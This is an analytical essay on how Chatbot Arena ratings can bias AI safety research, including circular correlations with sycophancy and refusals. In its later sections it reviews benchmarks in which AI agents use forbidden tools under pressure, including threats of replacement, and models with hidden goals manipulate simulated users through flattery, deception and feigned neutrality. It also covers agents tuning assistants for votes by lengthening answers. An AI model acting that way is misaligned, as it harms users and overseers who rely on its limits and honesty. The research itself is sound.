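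| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%, while MMLU accuracy declined slightly. In an ordinary Elo conversion, that increase against the same opponent equals about 205 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and don't carry over to broader ability.

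The experiment shows that a model can improve substantially on Arena-style prompts while its academic knowledge stays the same. It doesn't show a 205-point gain on Arena, because people didn't vote on the answers. MMLU is also a weak test of whether anything else improved, because it mostly measures knowledge from pretraining, which this kind of fine-tuning seldom changes. If the Arena examples included answers from stronger models, the fine-tuned copies may have learned to explain and organise their answers better, which would also help on other open-ended tasks.

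How much the leading companies gain this way is unknown. The researchers expect their estimate to be low, because they used less data than the large companies have and did not try to find the best mix. But the leading companies already have many conversations from their own products, so Arena's prompts may add less to their training than they added here.

### Models that stop getting battles

Of the 243 public models in the study, 205 averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired, and Singh and colleagues call the rest "silently deprecated". Counting both official and silent deprecations, Arena had retired about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary models, a modest gap between open and proprietary models.

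Retiring a model doesn't by itself lower its rating, because its old battles are still used to fit the ratings. But retirement can affect the ranking if the prompts change afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with one kind common in the first half and the other in the second. Withdrawing one model halfway through changed the positions of all four, but they had chosen win rates that made this likely. For example, one model beat the retired model 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second. The simulation shows that retirement can change a ranking, but it doesn't measure how much retirement has changed Arena's ranking.

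The effect would vary between the models in a safety study. A small open model from 2024 may have a rating based almost entirely on that year's prompts. English made up over 80% of Arena's prompts in April 2023 and just over half in January 2025, so a retired model that was good at Russian or Chinese would have had fewer chances to show it than a current one.

### Arena's reply

Arena, then named LMArena, answered in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. Some of the disagreements turn out to be smaller than they sound:

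| Singh and colleagues | LMArena's answer | Where the dispute stands |
|---|---|---|
| Fully open-source models got 8.9% of the data | Open models make up 40.9% | Settled. LMArena includes open-weight models such as Llama. By the researchers' own figures the two groups got 38.6% |
| Identical copies got different ratings | The confidence intervals overlap | Both are right, since selection works on exactly this noise |
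| An unstated policy lets a few companies test many variants | The testing policy has been public since March 2024, and any developer can submit variants | Partly settled. LMArena promised to say explicitly that all developers may test several variants, and the policy now does |
| Training on Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The test was ArenaHard, which has no human votes | LMArena is right about the test, which the paper also names |
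| Testing ten variants can add about 100 points | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Nearly settled for luck, open for real differences |

The 100-point figure was the weakest part of the paper. A summary of its findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 for twenty. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed.

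For identical variants, the paper's estimate is close to LMArena's after two corrections. An appendix to the paper gives 17.7 points as the expected overstatement for the best of fifty copies with 3,000 votes each. That figure comes from an approximation that overshoots, and the exact expected maximum is about 14. The calculation also leaves out ties, which make ratings less noisy. If 30% of battles end in a tie, the figure drops to about 12, almost the same as LMArena's 11.

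They still disagree about variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair defence of a ranking of voters' preferences, but it doesn't help someone using the rating to measure capability, because the variant voters like best may not be the most capable.

In its first response, on X, LMArena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. This rule stops a company from advertising an unreleased variant's score. Willison was still disappointed, with some reason, because a developer can test dozens of variants and release the winner while the other scores stay hidden.

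LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying they submit more variants because they develop more models. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. That comparison leaves out Meta and Google, which had the most variants in the study. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and suspect that only some developers knew about private testing, which LMArena's reply neither confirms nor rules out.

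In their slides for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, the researchers kept all four main findings: selection among private variants, unequal data, the risk of overfitting, and unreliable rankings after models are retired.

### The rules since then

Arena's current policy allows any developer to test several variants at once, within the site's capacity. Each variant runs under its own code name until it has at least 1,000 votes or the developer withdraws it. Arena gives the developer the results in private, along with conversation data. For a public model, however, nobody can stop testing once it starts, and Arena publishes the score.

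On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that it had tested anonymously before their release. The tag stays until the model has received enough votes after release. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had planned to require 2,000 such votes, but only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The final rule covers every anonymously tested model but has no stated vote threshold. For a safety study, the tag is a useful warning that luck may still be inflating a score, but it doesn't show whether a company chose the model for its appeal.

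Arena also now requires a developer that wants a score published at a model's early release on Arena to confirm in writing that the later public release will be identical. If Arena finds a difference, as it should in a repeat of the Maverick case, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

The policy omits two stronger measures that Singh and colleagues had asked for, the publication of every private score and a fixed limit on variants, such as three at a time per developer. It does provide for a public list of retired models, and it requires at least one public model in every battle. Only 20% of battles must be between two public models, so private variants could take part in up to 80% of them.

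Developers and their supporters could also try to raise a rating by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues didn't look for this, but they cite research showing that determined users can often work out which model wrote an answer, and that a modest number of coordinated votes can move a ranking. Arena uses bot detection, limits on votes from one internet address and, since September 2025, its filter for anomalous voters. Outsiders can't measure how much manipulation gets through, because Arena filters the votes before releasing any.

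### Arena's customers

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. Annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026 and reached $100 million by June. In October, investors put in $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

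Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note for investors, describes a conflict of interest in which Arena publicly ranks the same companies that pay it for private evaluations. Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests and ranked more than 400 public models. It also depends on repeat business. Constantin reports that its chief executive acknowledges that customers pay by use and that the income is not recurring. Arena therefore has a reason to keep its largest customers happy, for instance by letting them test many variants.

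Arena responds that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and that it has begun to fill this role, according to the funding announcement quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena also says in its policy that its ranking software is open source and that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases. Auditors can use that data to catch errors in how Arena turns public votes into ratings, but they can't tell how many variants a paying customer tried, because the data leaves out the private battles.

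Neither Sacra nor Singh and colleagues allege that a payment has changed a rating. But in October 2026 Arena extended its rankings to safety with an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models led the first table and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth. Researchers who plot this index against Arena's text rating would be taking both measures from a company that sells services to the developers they are comparing.

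### Errors that differ by company

Independent errors in a set of ratings mostly make a trend look flatter than it is, but errors that a company's models share can produce a trend where none exists.

Two hypothetical companies each have three models that deserve ratings of 1,400, 1,450 and 1,500. The first company's testing and training on Arena data add 30 points to each of its models' ratings, while the second company's ratings are accurate. In a sycophancy test, each of the first company's models flatters users 20% of the time, and each of the second company's does so 10% of the time. A line fitted to the flattery rates against the deserved ratings is flat. Against the published ratings, it rises by about four percentage points for every 100 rating points. A study using the published ratings could therefore report that flattery increases with capability, when it actually differs only between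 the two companies.

The 30-point figure is invented, and nobody outside Arena and the developers can work out the true figure for each company. The 2025 counts found 27 private variants from Meta and none that anyone could identify from Anthropic. Luck alone should now add only a few points to the score of a leading model with tens of thousands of votes. The advantage from picking the variant that voters like most doesn't shrink as votes accumulate, and the Maverick case suggests that tuning a model for voters can affect its score far more than luck does.

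Fitting a separate line for each company would solve the problem in this example, because both lines would be flat. But this works only if all of a company's models have the same error. A company has more reason to run private tests on its flagship than on a small, cheap model, so the flagship's rating may be more inflated. The gap between the company's best and worst models would then look wider than the difference in their abilities, even on a plot of that company's models alone.

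## Why a safety measure plotted against the rating can be circular

Suppose voters reward flattery a little, and flattery has nothing to do with capability. A plot of flattery against the Arena rating will still slope upwards, because flattery raises the rating. The comparison is circular because the behaviour that the safety test measures also affects the rating it is compared with. We can use a simple model to work out how large this effect can get and when researchers can ignore it.

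### A trend that isn't there

Write a model's rating as

R = C + bF + e

Here C is capability, F is how much the model flatters, and b is how much voters reward flattery. The last term, e, covers everything else that affects the rating, such as sampling error and voters' preference for bullet points. Suppose C and F are independent, each with a variance of 1, b is 0.5, and e has a variance of 0.25.

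The variances of independent terms add up, with b squared:

Var(R) = 1 + 0.5² × 1 + 0.25 = 1.5

Only the term bF links the rating to flattery, so their covariance is 0.5, and

corr(R, F) = 0.5 / √1.5 = 0.41

Among forty models, a correlation of 0.41 would be statistically significant by the usual test. The researchers would report that more capable models flatter more, although capability has no effect on flattery in this example.

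The false trend can appear even though the rating here is a good measure of capability by ordinary standards, with a correlation of 0.82. If two traits are independent, their squared correlations with the rating can't add up to more than 1, so a rating that correlates at 0.82 with capability can still correlate at up to 0.58 with something unrelated to it. If the correlation with capability is 0.9, the limit is still 0.44. Showing that Arena ratings track benchmark scores is therefore not enough to rule out a false trend.

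More votes don't help either, because they only reduce the sampling error in e. If e were zero, the false correlation would rise slightly, to 0.45.

The correlation between safety scores and the rating would be weaker if the safety test measured something a little different from what voters see. If test scores correlate at 0.5 with the flattery in Arena answers, and the rest of the score is unrelated to the rating, the correlation in the plot halves from 0.40 to 0.20.

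### Real trends that disappear

The opposite error is just as easy to make. Capability might reduce flattery, for instance because a model that knows the right answer is less likely to adopt the user's wrong one. Let the correlation between C and F be −0.5 and keep everything else the same. The covariance between rating and flattery now has two parts:

Cov(R, F) = Cov(C, F) + b × Var(F) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0

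The plot is flat despite a real improvement. If the true correlation were −0.3, the plot would show +0.18, and the researchers would get the direction wrong. A flat plot is therefore poor evidence that capability makes no difference to flattery.

For refusals, b is negative because voters mark them down. If b is −0.5 and refusing is unrelated to capability, refusal rates correlate with ratings at −0.41, so models would appear to refuse less as they become more capable. If more capable models actually refuse more, perhaps because they recognise more of the dangerous requests, a true correlation of +0.5 between capability and refusal gives a flat plot with the same b.

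Circularity can also exaggerate a real trend. Suppose a study counts refusals of harmless requests, and better models do refuse fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.3. If b is −0.5, the correlation in the plot is −0.60.

### Training that raises both

Rating and flattery can rise together even if voters don't care about flattery. Developers train models on human preferences, which may make answers clearer, better organised and more flattering. Let T be the amount of such training, independent of capability and with a variance of 1. If this training adds 0.5T to the rating, and T correlates with flattery at 0.6, the rating and flattery correlate at 0.24 even when b is zero.

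Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia give a theory of the second half of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Under the theory, light training against a reward model (a predictor of people's preferences) changes the chance of agreeing with a user's false belief by about

β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the chance of agreeing before the training and β is the training's strength. If a chatbot agrees 20% of the time, β is 0.5 and agreeing earns one unit more reward, the rate rises to about 28%. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the rate rises by half a percentage point. A chatbot that is sure of its facts therefore has little to lose from a biased reward, which is one way for capability to reduce flattery while the rating hides it.

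Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on many factual questions that each included a user's mistake. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The answers that agreed had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. So training on these rewards would push a model towards correction on most questions, and the overall effect depends on the mix of questions.

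They conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as Arena's voters do. If so, training on Arena votes may produce a more flattering model than training on the choices of independent judges. No published work appears to have tested this on Arena's data.

There is weaker evidence that preference training is the main source of flattery. In the three open models that Yang and colleagues tested, at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after preference training was already present before it. The largest later increase, from 82% to 94% on a test of opinions, occurred in a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check. T may therefore have to stand for everything that turns a raw model into a chatbot. But these are small models with public training recipes, and a company that trains much harder on its users' approval could get a different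 result.

There is better evidence for the first half, that training on votes can raise a rating without raising capability. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant, and people compared the assistants on a voting site modelled on Chatbot Arena. Each agent then received its own assistant's 213 to 276 battles, with the votes, and had three more days to improve the assistant.

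Eight of the ten assistants rose in rating relative to NVIDIA's own version of the model, which took part in both rounds. The median gain across all ten was 28 points with style control on. Benchmark scores hardly changed, and their changes were unrelated to the changes in rating (rank correlation −0.19). The correlation between ratings and benchmark progress fell from 0.72 before the agents saw the votes to 0.30 afterwards.

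One assistant gained 172 points as its typical answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Its benchmark progress rose by 4 points, on a scale where 100 means matching NVIDIA's version. Some of the 172-point gain was probably deserved, because 61 tokens is too short for many questions. But another agent decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its assistant to write more.

With ten assistants, a correlation needs to be about 0.65 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate link between the two changes. The agents also had extra time and computing power in the second round, and Huang, Wang and colleagues say they haven't isolated the effect of the votes. They didn't measure flattery, but they did measure how much useful help the assistants gave with harmful requests, which rose in some cases and fell in others. On a scale where higher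 is worse, one assistant that gained 68 rating points worsened from 2.6 to 24.5, while the one that gained 172 points improved from 12.2 to 1.2.

Llama 4 is a commercial example. In an interview that Willison quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the released version ranked lower because it had not been tuned for Arena.

### Choosing models from the top of the list

Researchers with a small budget may test only the leading models. If they choose those models by Arena rating, R, they create a correlation between capability and flattery in their sample that doesn't exist among models in general.

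*Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) explains the problem using the example of a school that admits pupils on a total score for grades, test results and sport. Even if grades and sporting ability are unrelated among applicants, they are negatively related among the pupils who get in, because anyone with poor grades must have been good at something else.

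The same thing happens at the top of the Arena rankings. If two models have the same rating, the one that flatters less must be more capable or have more of whatever is in e. In the example with b = 0.5, where capability and flattery have no true link, they correlate at −0.63 among models with equal ratings and at −0.45 among the top tenth of models.

This problem affects researchers who distrust the rating and plot flattery against a benchmark instead. If they still picked their models from the top of Arena's list, they will wrongly conclude that more capable models flatter less. Plotting flattery against the rating for the same top tenth of models would show a weak upward trend of 0.18, which is also wrong. The trend is weak because these models' ratings vary so little.

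Comparing the top-rated models with the rest is also misleading. In the example, models in the top tenth flatter users 0.72 standard deviations more than the average model does. They have also been luckier than average, a problem that *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) studies in leaderboards generally.

An apparent trade-off can also arise by chance when only a few models are compared. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two safety benchmarks for AI agents had a rank correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was +0.02 with eighteen models.

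### What style control repairs

Style control removes the part of flattery (F) that correlates with length, headers, lists and bold type, and leaves the rest in the rating. If those features account for half the variance of F, and the fit estimates their effect correctly, the false correlation falls from 0.41 to 0.21. If they account for a tenth, it falls only to 0.37. For agreement with a user's false belief, 0.37 is probably closer, since a model can agree in one plain sentence.

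Ratings can still correlate with the features that style control measures. In the first round of the *RSI Arena* experiment, style control cut the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated assistants from 365 points to 208. But the controlled rating still correlated at 0.72 with an assistant's typical answer length, only slightly less than the 0.78 without the control. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the three lowest-rated assistants often gave very short or forced answers, which voters had good reason to mark down.

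Controlling for length can also replace one bias with another. If the control deducts too much for length, and flattering answers tend to be long, flattery will seem to fall as the rating rises.

### When the range is wide enough

The examples so far assume that voters' taste for flattery affects ratings a lot compared with differences in capability. Defenders of the rating can fairly object that this is untrue of the list as a whole. On Arena's November table, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 ranked 307th of 427 models, and ratings across the generations span hundreds of points. The biases from flattery and refusals, roughly estimated at 16 and 7 points, would barely change a trend over that range.

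The algebra bears this out. Let one unit in the model equal 20 rating points, so that one standard deviation of flattery is worth 10 points, which is probably generous. The other influences in e also have a standard deviation of 10 points. The table changes only the spread of capability among the models in the study:

| Standard deviation of C, in rating points | Variance of C in the model | Correlation in the plot if the true one is 0 | Correlation in the plot if the true one is −0.5 |
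|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0.10 | −0.42 |
| 50 | 6.25 | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.67 | +0.57 |

The plot comes close to the truth in both columns when the range of models is wide, but with a narrow range it shows a clear rise in flattery, whether capability actually has no effect on flattery or reduces it.

This gives a way to judge the imaginary study of forty models, in which sycophancy rose by five percentage points for every 100 rating points. Suppose the models' sycophancy rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If capability has a standard deviation of 100 rating points, circularity alone would produce a rise of about one percentage point per 100 rating points, which leaves most of the finding unexplained by circularity. If capability has a standard deviation of 50 rating points, circularity would produce nearly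 four of the five percentage points.

The top fifteen models in late November were within 34 points of each other, and their ratings had a standard deviation of about 10 points, no more than the table's assumed value for flattery alone. The table's last two rows apply most directly to a group that researchers chose without looking at the rating, such as each company's latest flagship. In a group taken from the top of the ranking, the safety measure will correlate less with the rating, but the rating will also be a weaker measure of capability. In the original example, the rating and capability correlate at 0.82 across all models and at only 0.50 in the top tenth.

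The argument from range holds for voters' direct reaction to flattery, but it assumes a bias of tens of points at most. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick ranked thirty places apart, which suggests that heavy tuning for voters can add more than that. A wide range can also depend on very few models. If thirty-five models lie within 30 points of each other and five old ones lie far below, those five largely determine the slope.

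Comparing a wide range of models doesn't help either if developers have tuned each generation harder for users' approval than the last. Flattery and capability would then both rise over time, so flattery would rise with any score that is higher for newer models, including a maths benchmark score. That trend would be real and not circular, but capability wouldn't be its cause.

### Which measures are most exposed

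How far circularity can distort a plot depends on how strongly voters react to a behaviour, how often they meet it, and how closely the safety test matches what they meet. On these grounds the common safety measures fall roughly into this order, from most exposed to least:

| Safety measure | What Arena's text voters see of it | Likely distortion against the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The refusal itself, often beside a full answer | Refusals seem to fall with capability |
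| Sycophancy | Agreement and praise in reply to their own messages | Sycophancy seems to rise |
| Hallucination | False claims, which they often miss | Either direction |
| Manipulation | Persuasive wording, which they may not recognise | Small, probably upwards |
| Agentic misconduct | Nothing | None directly |

Measures of refusal and sycophancy are the most prone to this circularity, to a similar degree. Voters react far more strongly to a single refusal than to a single sycophantic answer, but their conversations include claims they might want confirmed far more often than requests a model declines. The degree of circularity depends more on the choice of test for sycophancy than for refusal, because several popular sycophancy tests look nothing like an Arena conversation.

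Hallucination is common on Arena. Arena's *Factuality in the Arena* (2026) describes an automated check of 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles. Answers contained five checkable claims on average and 87% of the claims were true, so there were about two false claims for every three answers. Models' factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with their ratings from votes, so voters evidently miss many errors. Song, in *Advancing AI Factuality via Comprehensive Evaluation*, likewise found that crowd workers often missed errors that experts reliably identified in long answers.

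The direction of the distortion is uncertain because several effects compete. Errors that users notice lose votes. A long answer full of facts can win votes for looking thorough, but it also gives the model more chances to be wrong. If a hallucination test counts refusals as error-free, cautious models will do well on the test and badly on Arena, and hallucination will seem to rise with capability.

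Since July 2026 Arena has also offered an optional ranking that combines votes with these factuality checks, which are weighted at 25% by default. This ranking may be a better guide to which model to use, but it would be a poor measure of capability in a study of hallucination. False claims directly lower a model's score, so hallucination would seem to fall as capability rises partly because of how Arena built the score.

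It is harder to tell whether a measure of manipulation is circular, because there is little evidence of how Arena's voters react to manipulation. A test that counts emotional appeals measures something voters can see, and some appeals overlap with flattery. But manipulation works partly by going unnoticed, and it often takes several turns, whereas about 87% of the battles in the public dataset Pasch used to study refusals had only one prompt.

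Text battles cannot reveal agentic misconduct, which occurs when a model uses tools to act on a user's behalf. Arena's own Alignment Index instead uses 90,000 agent sessions with 27 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between its safety score and the Arena rating.

Some exposure may remain even here, because models that behave badly in one way often behave badly in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 leading models on 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and scheming, and found that a general factor explained much of the variation across the behaviours. In the original example, if misconduct correlates at 0.4 with the flattery that voters see and has no other connection with the rating, it will correlate with the rating at 0.16.

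## Safety studies that plotted their results against the rating

Three AI safety studies from 2025 and 2026 compare their benchmark results with Arena ratings and draw conclusions about capability. *PropensityBench* measures how often AI agents use a forbidden tool under pressure. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much chatbots manipulate a simulated user. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tests, among other things, how well models resist false information. Giskard, the company behind Phare, later added newer models in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025).

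| Safety measure | Models with a rating | Date of the ratings | Reported link with the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool use | 12 | 15 October 2025 | Almost none (correlation about 0.10) |
| Manipulation | 12 of 13 | 12 May 2026 | Higher-rated models manipulate more, with one exception |
| Phare, first version | 17 | Not given | Higher-rated models do slightly worse on three tests |
| Phare, second version | Not given | Not given | Higher-rated models hallucinate less, but are no less biased |

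The first two studies probably used style-controlled ratings, because Arena's default text table included style control on both known dates. The first Phare results came out in April 2025, before the default table included style control, and the second version came out in December, after it had been added.

### Forbidden tools under pressure

In each *PropensityBench* scenario, an agent has a job and two tools that could finish it. One tool is safe, and the agent's instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always fails with an error the agent can't fix. The agent then gets up to twelve messages of increasing urgency, which might shorten the deadline or hint that the company will replace the agent. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point.

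The benchmark has 5,874 such scenarios about cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves or gather resources. The last column of the table comes from a version in which the forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name, although the agent still gets the same warning about it:

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
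| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
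| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The researchers plotted the middle column against the ratings, found a correlation of about 0.10, and concluded that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety. The sign of the correlation is unclear. In the plot's caption, it is between the rating and forbidden tool use, but in the main text it is between the rating and safety. Safety is 100 minus the forbidden tool use score, so if one correlation is +0.10, the other must be -0.10.

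The sign hardly matters, because twelve models are too few to show that two things are unrelated. The usual way to get a confidence interval for a correlation r is to convert it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.10 and twelve models, z is also 0.10 and the standard error is one third. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval from −0.50 to 0.64. With the opposite sign, it runs from −0.64 to 0.50. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trend in one direction, a fairly strong one in the other, or no trend at all.

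If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of twelve models would find a statistically significant correlation only about 40% of the time. Narrowing the confidence interval to within 0.2 of zero would require almost 100 models.

Even the wide interval should be wider, because its calculation assumes that the models are independent. The twelve models come from five companies, and models from the same company tend to score alike. All three Google models used the forbidden tool in at least 68% of scenarios, while none of OpenAI's four reached 50%. The company accounts for 71% of the variance in the scores under pressure, while the rating, with a correlation of 0.10, accounts for 1%. Five arbitrary groups of these sizes would explain 36% on average.

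Differences between companies could also hide a trend. The larger Llama 3.1 model used the forbidden tool less often than the smaller one, and o3 used it least often of OpenAI's four models. Even if forbidden tool use falls with capability within most companies, Google's high scores could flatten the line across all twelve models.

The result may also depend on which score is plotted against the rating. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the third-lowest score without pressure and the second-highest with it, so a plot of the scores without pressure could look quite different.

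Circularity is a minor concern here, since Arena's text voters never see an agent choose a tool. The weaker claim that capable models aren't automatically safe still holds, even without a correlation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the top models on Arena and had the worst score under pressure. That one case shows that a high rating doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, but it doesn't show that capability has no effect on safety.

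### Manipulation of a simulated user

Yue and colleagues gave each of 13 models a hidden goal and a description of a user's weak points. In a typical scenario, the user asks for help with a purchase or a life decision, and the model tries to steer them over four turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. Before each reply, the model wrote notes on its strategy that the user never saw.

GPT-4o also judged the notes and replies, scoring each of 15 manipulation strategies from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Each model went through 1,000 scenarios.

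Four models averaged more than 30 points, and statistical tests separated them from all the others. Twelve of the 13 models had an Arena rating, and these four were all among the five rated above 1,420. The table shows those five, with the average length of their notes and replies per turn:

| Model | Arena rating | Manipulation score | Length of notes | Length of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1492 | Above 30 | 207 | 458 |
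| GPT-5.4 | 1468 | Lower | 106 | 911 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1462 | Above 30 | 379 | 643 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1448 | Above 30 | 297 | 651 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1424 | Above 30 | 180 | 395 |

Yue and colleagues conclude that stronger general capabilities may increase the risk of manipulation, but that GPT-5.4 shows the two do not always rise together, perhaps because of how OpenAI trained it.

The pattern is unlikely to be luck. Of the 495 ways to choose four models from twelve, only five take all four from the five highest-rated, so chance alone would produce this result about 1% of the time. The thirteenth model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, was in the lower group but had no rating. If its rating were also above 1,420, there would be two exceptions, and the probability would rise to about 2%.

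Whether capability causes this pattern is much less clear. The five top-rated models are also the five newest of the twelve, so any change in how companies trained chatbots between 2023 and 2026 could produce the same pattern. The lower-rated group consists mostly of older or cheaper models. The study's only Anthropic models are two versions of Haiku, the company's small model, so it can't show whether a leading Claude model would be another exception.

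The hidden goal is a more direct explanation. A model that follows instructions well will pursue the goal it was given, and this test counts that as manipulation. Capability would then raise the score, but the score would measure how a model behaves when told to steer someone, which may differ from how it treats users by default. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 1.03.

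The judge may also have affected the ranking. It was told to look for as many strategies as possible, to count even one extra sentence of empathy as possible manipulation, and not to give zeros lightly. More text gives such a judge more to flag, and the four high scorers wrote replies about 40% longer on average than the other nine models. Reply length can't fully explain the ranking, because GPT-5.4 wrote the longest replies of all and scored low. But it also wrote the shortest notes, which the judge searched for intent, so its low score may partly mean that it wrote down less of its strategy. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest notes and still scored below 30.

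The judge's scores correlated only moderately (0.46) with those of fourteen human annotators, who scored 1,680 dialogues from six of the models. This figure adjusts for how harshly each annotator marked. Averaging over 1,000 scenarios removes most of the random error in a model's score, but it would not remove any systematic preference for one style of writing.

### How much of the manipulation score is flattery

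Two of the 15 strategies are forms of sycophancy. One, knowingly agreeing with a user's mistake, was rare. The other, winning trust through flattery and excessive empathy, was one of the three most common strategies, each of which averaged more than 3 points out of 10. The manipulation score therefore includes behavior that Arena's voters can see and may reward, which makes part of the comparison circular.

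A re-analysis could subtract the two sycophancy scores from each model's total and compare the remainder with the ratings. If the same four models still led, voters' preference for flattery couldn't explain the pattern. If the gap mostly disappeared, the finding would be more about sycophancy than manipulation. The published tables aren't enough for this re-analysis because the paper shows each model's scores by strategy only in charts.

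Separate sycophancy tests give some evidence on whether flattery drives the manipulation scores. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' replies to people in personal and workplace conflicts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most sycophantic, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had relatively low or moderate sycophancy scores. The results for Gemini and GPT-5.4 fit the flattery explanation, but Kimi's don't, because its manipulation score was among the highest.

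The result is also less likely to be purely circular because the models' ratings span a wide range, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Flattery could matter more among the top five models, whose ratings are within 68 points of each other.

A second re-analysis could keep only the strategies that influenced the simulated user. The judge also rated the user's resistance, meaning how well they held on to their own judgement. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were strongly correlated with lower resistance (−0.81 and −0.73). The correlations were weaker for the three common strategies, which were flattery (−0.33), tactical deception (−0.14) and strategic sandbagging (+0.34). In tactical deception, the model claims to share the user's goals while steering elsewhere. In strategic sandbagging, it hides a firm preference behind apparent neutrality. The most common strategies therefore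 seem to be among the less effective ones, and a ranking by effective manipulation might look different.

The ratings date from the day Arena began to count battles from direct chats, so they may have changed somewhat by June. A small drop could put DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 1,424, below the 1,420 line, although it would stay in fifth place unless a lower-rated model overtook it.

### Resistance to false information

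The first version of Phare tested 17 models in English, French and Spanish. Its misinformation test uses questions that treat a story from a satirical website as real. One model, asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, described a secret agreement between France and Italy that never existed. Its debunking test presents conspiracy theories and medical myths with varying confidence, from "Could it be true that" to "I firmly believe that".

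*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), which presented Giskard's first Phare results, reported that the highest-ranked models on Arena are not necessarily the most resistant to hallucination. The evidence is a set of plots, one for each Phare test, in the appendix to the paper by Le Jeune and colleagues. They describe weak negative correlations for misinformation, debunking and tool use, meaning that higher-rated models did slightly worse, but they give no coefficients.

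With 17 models, a correlation has to be at least 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant. If one of the weak correlations were −0.2, its confidence interval would run from −0.62 to 0.31. So the plots can't establish that higher-rated models are worse at resisting false information. Dora's cautious wording is still correct, because one highly ranked model with a mediocre score is enough to show that the two rankings differ. The post also suggests that optimising for users' satisfaction can make models less accurate. That may be true, but Phare didn't test it, since it compared finished models and didn't vary their training.

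The scoring would tend to produce a negative correlation even if capability made no difference, because it rewards caution that loses votes on Arena. A model that refuses to discuss a claim gets full marks on the debunking test. The misinformation test also accepts a response in which the model says it isn't aware of the event.

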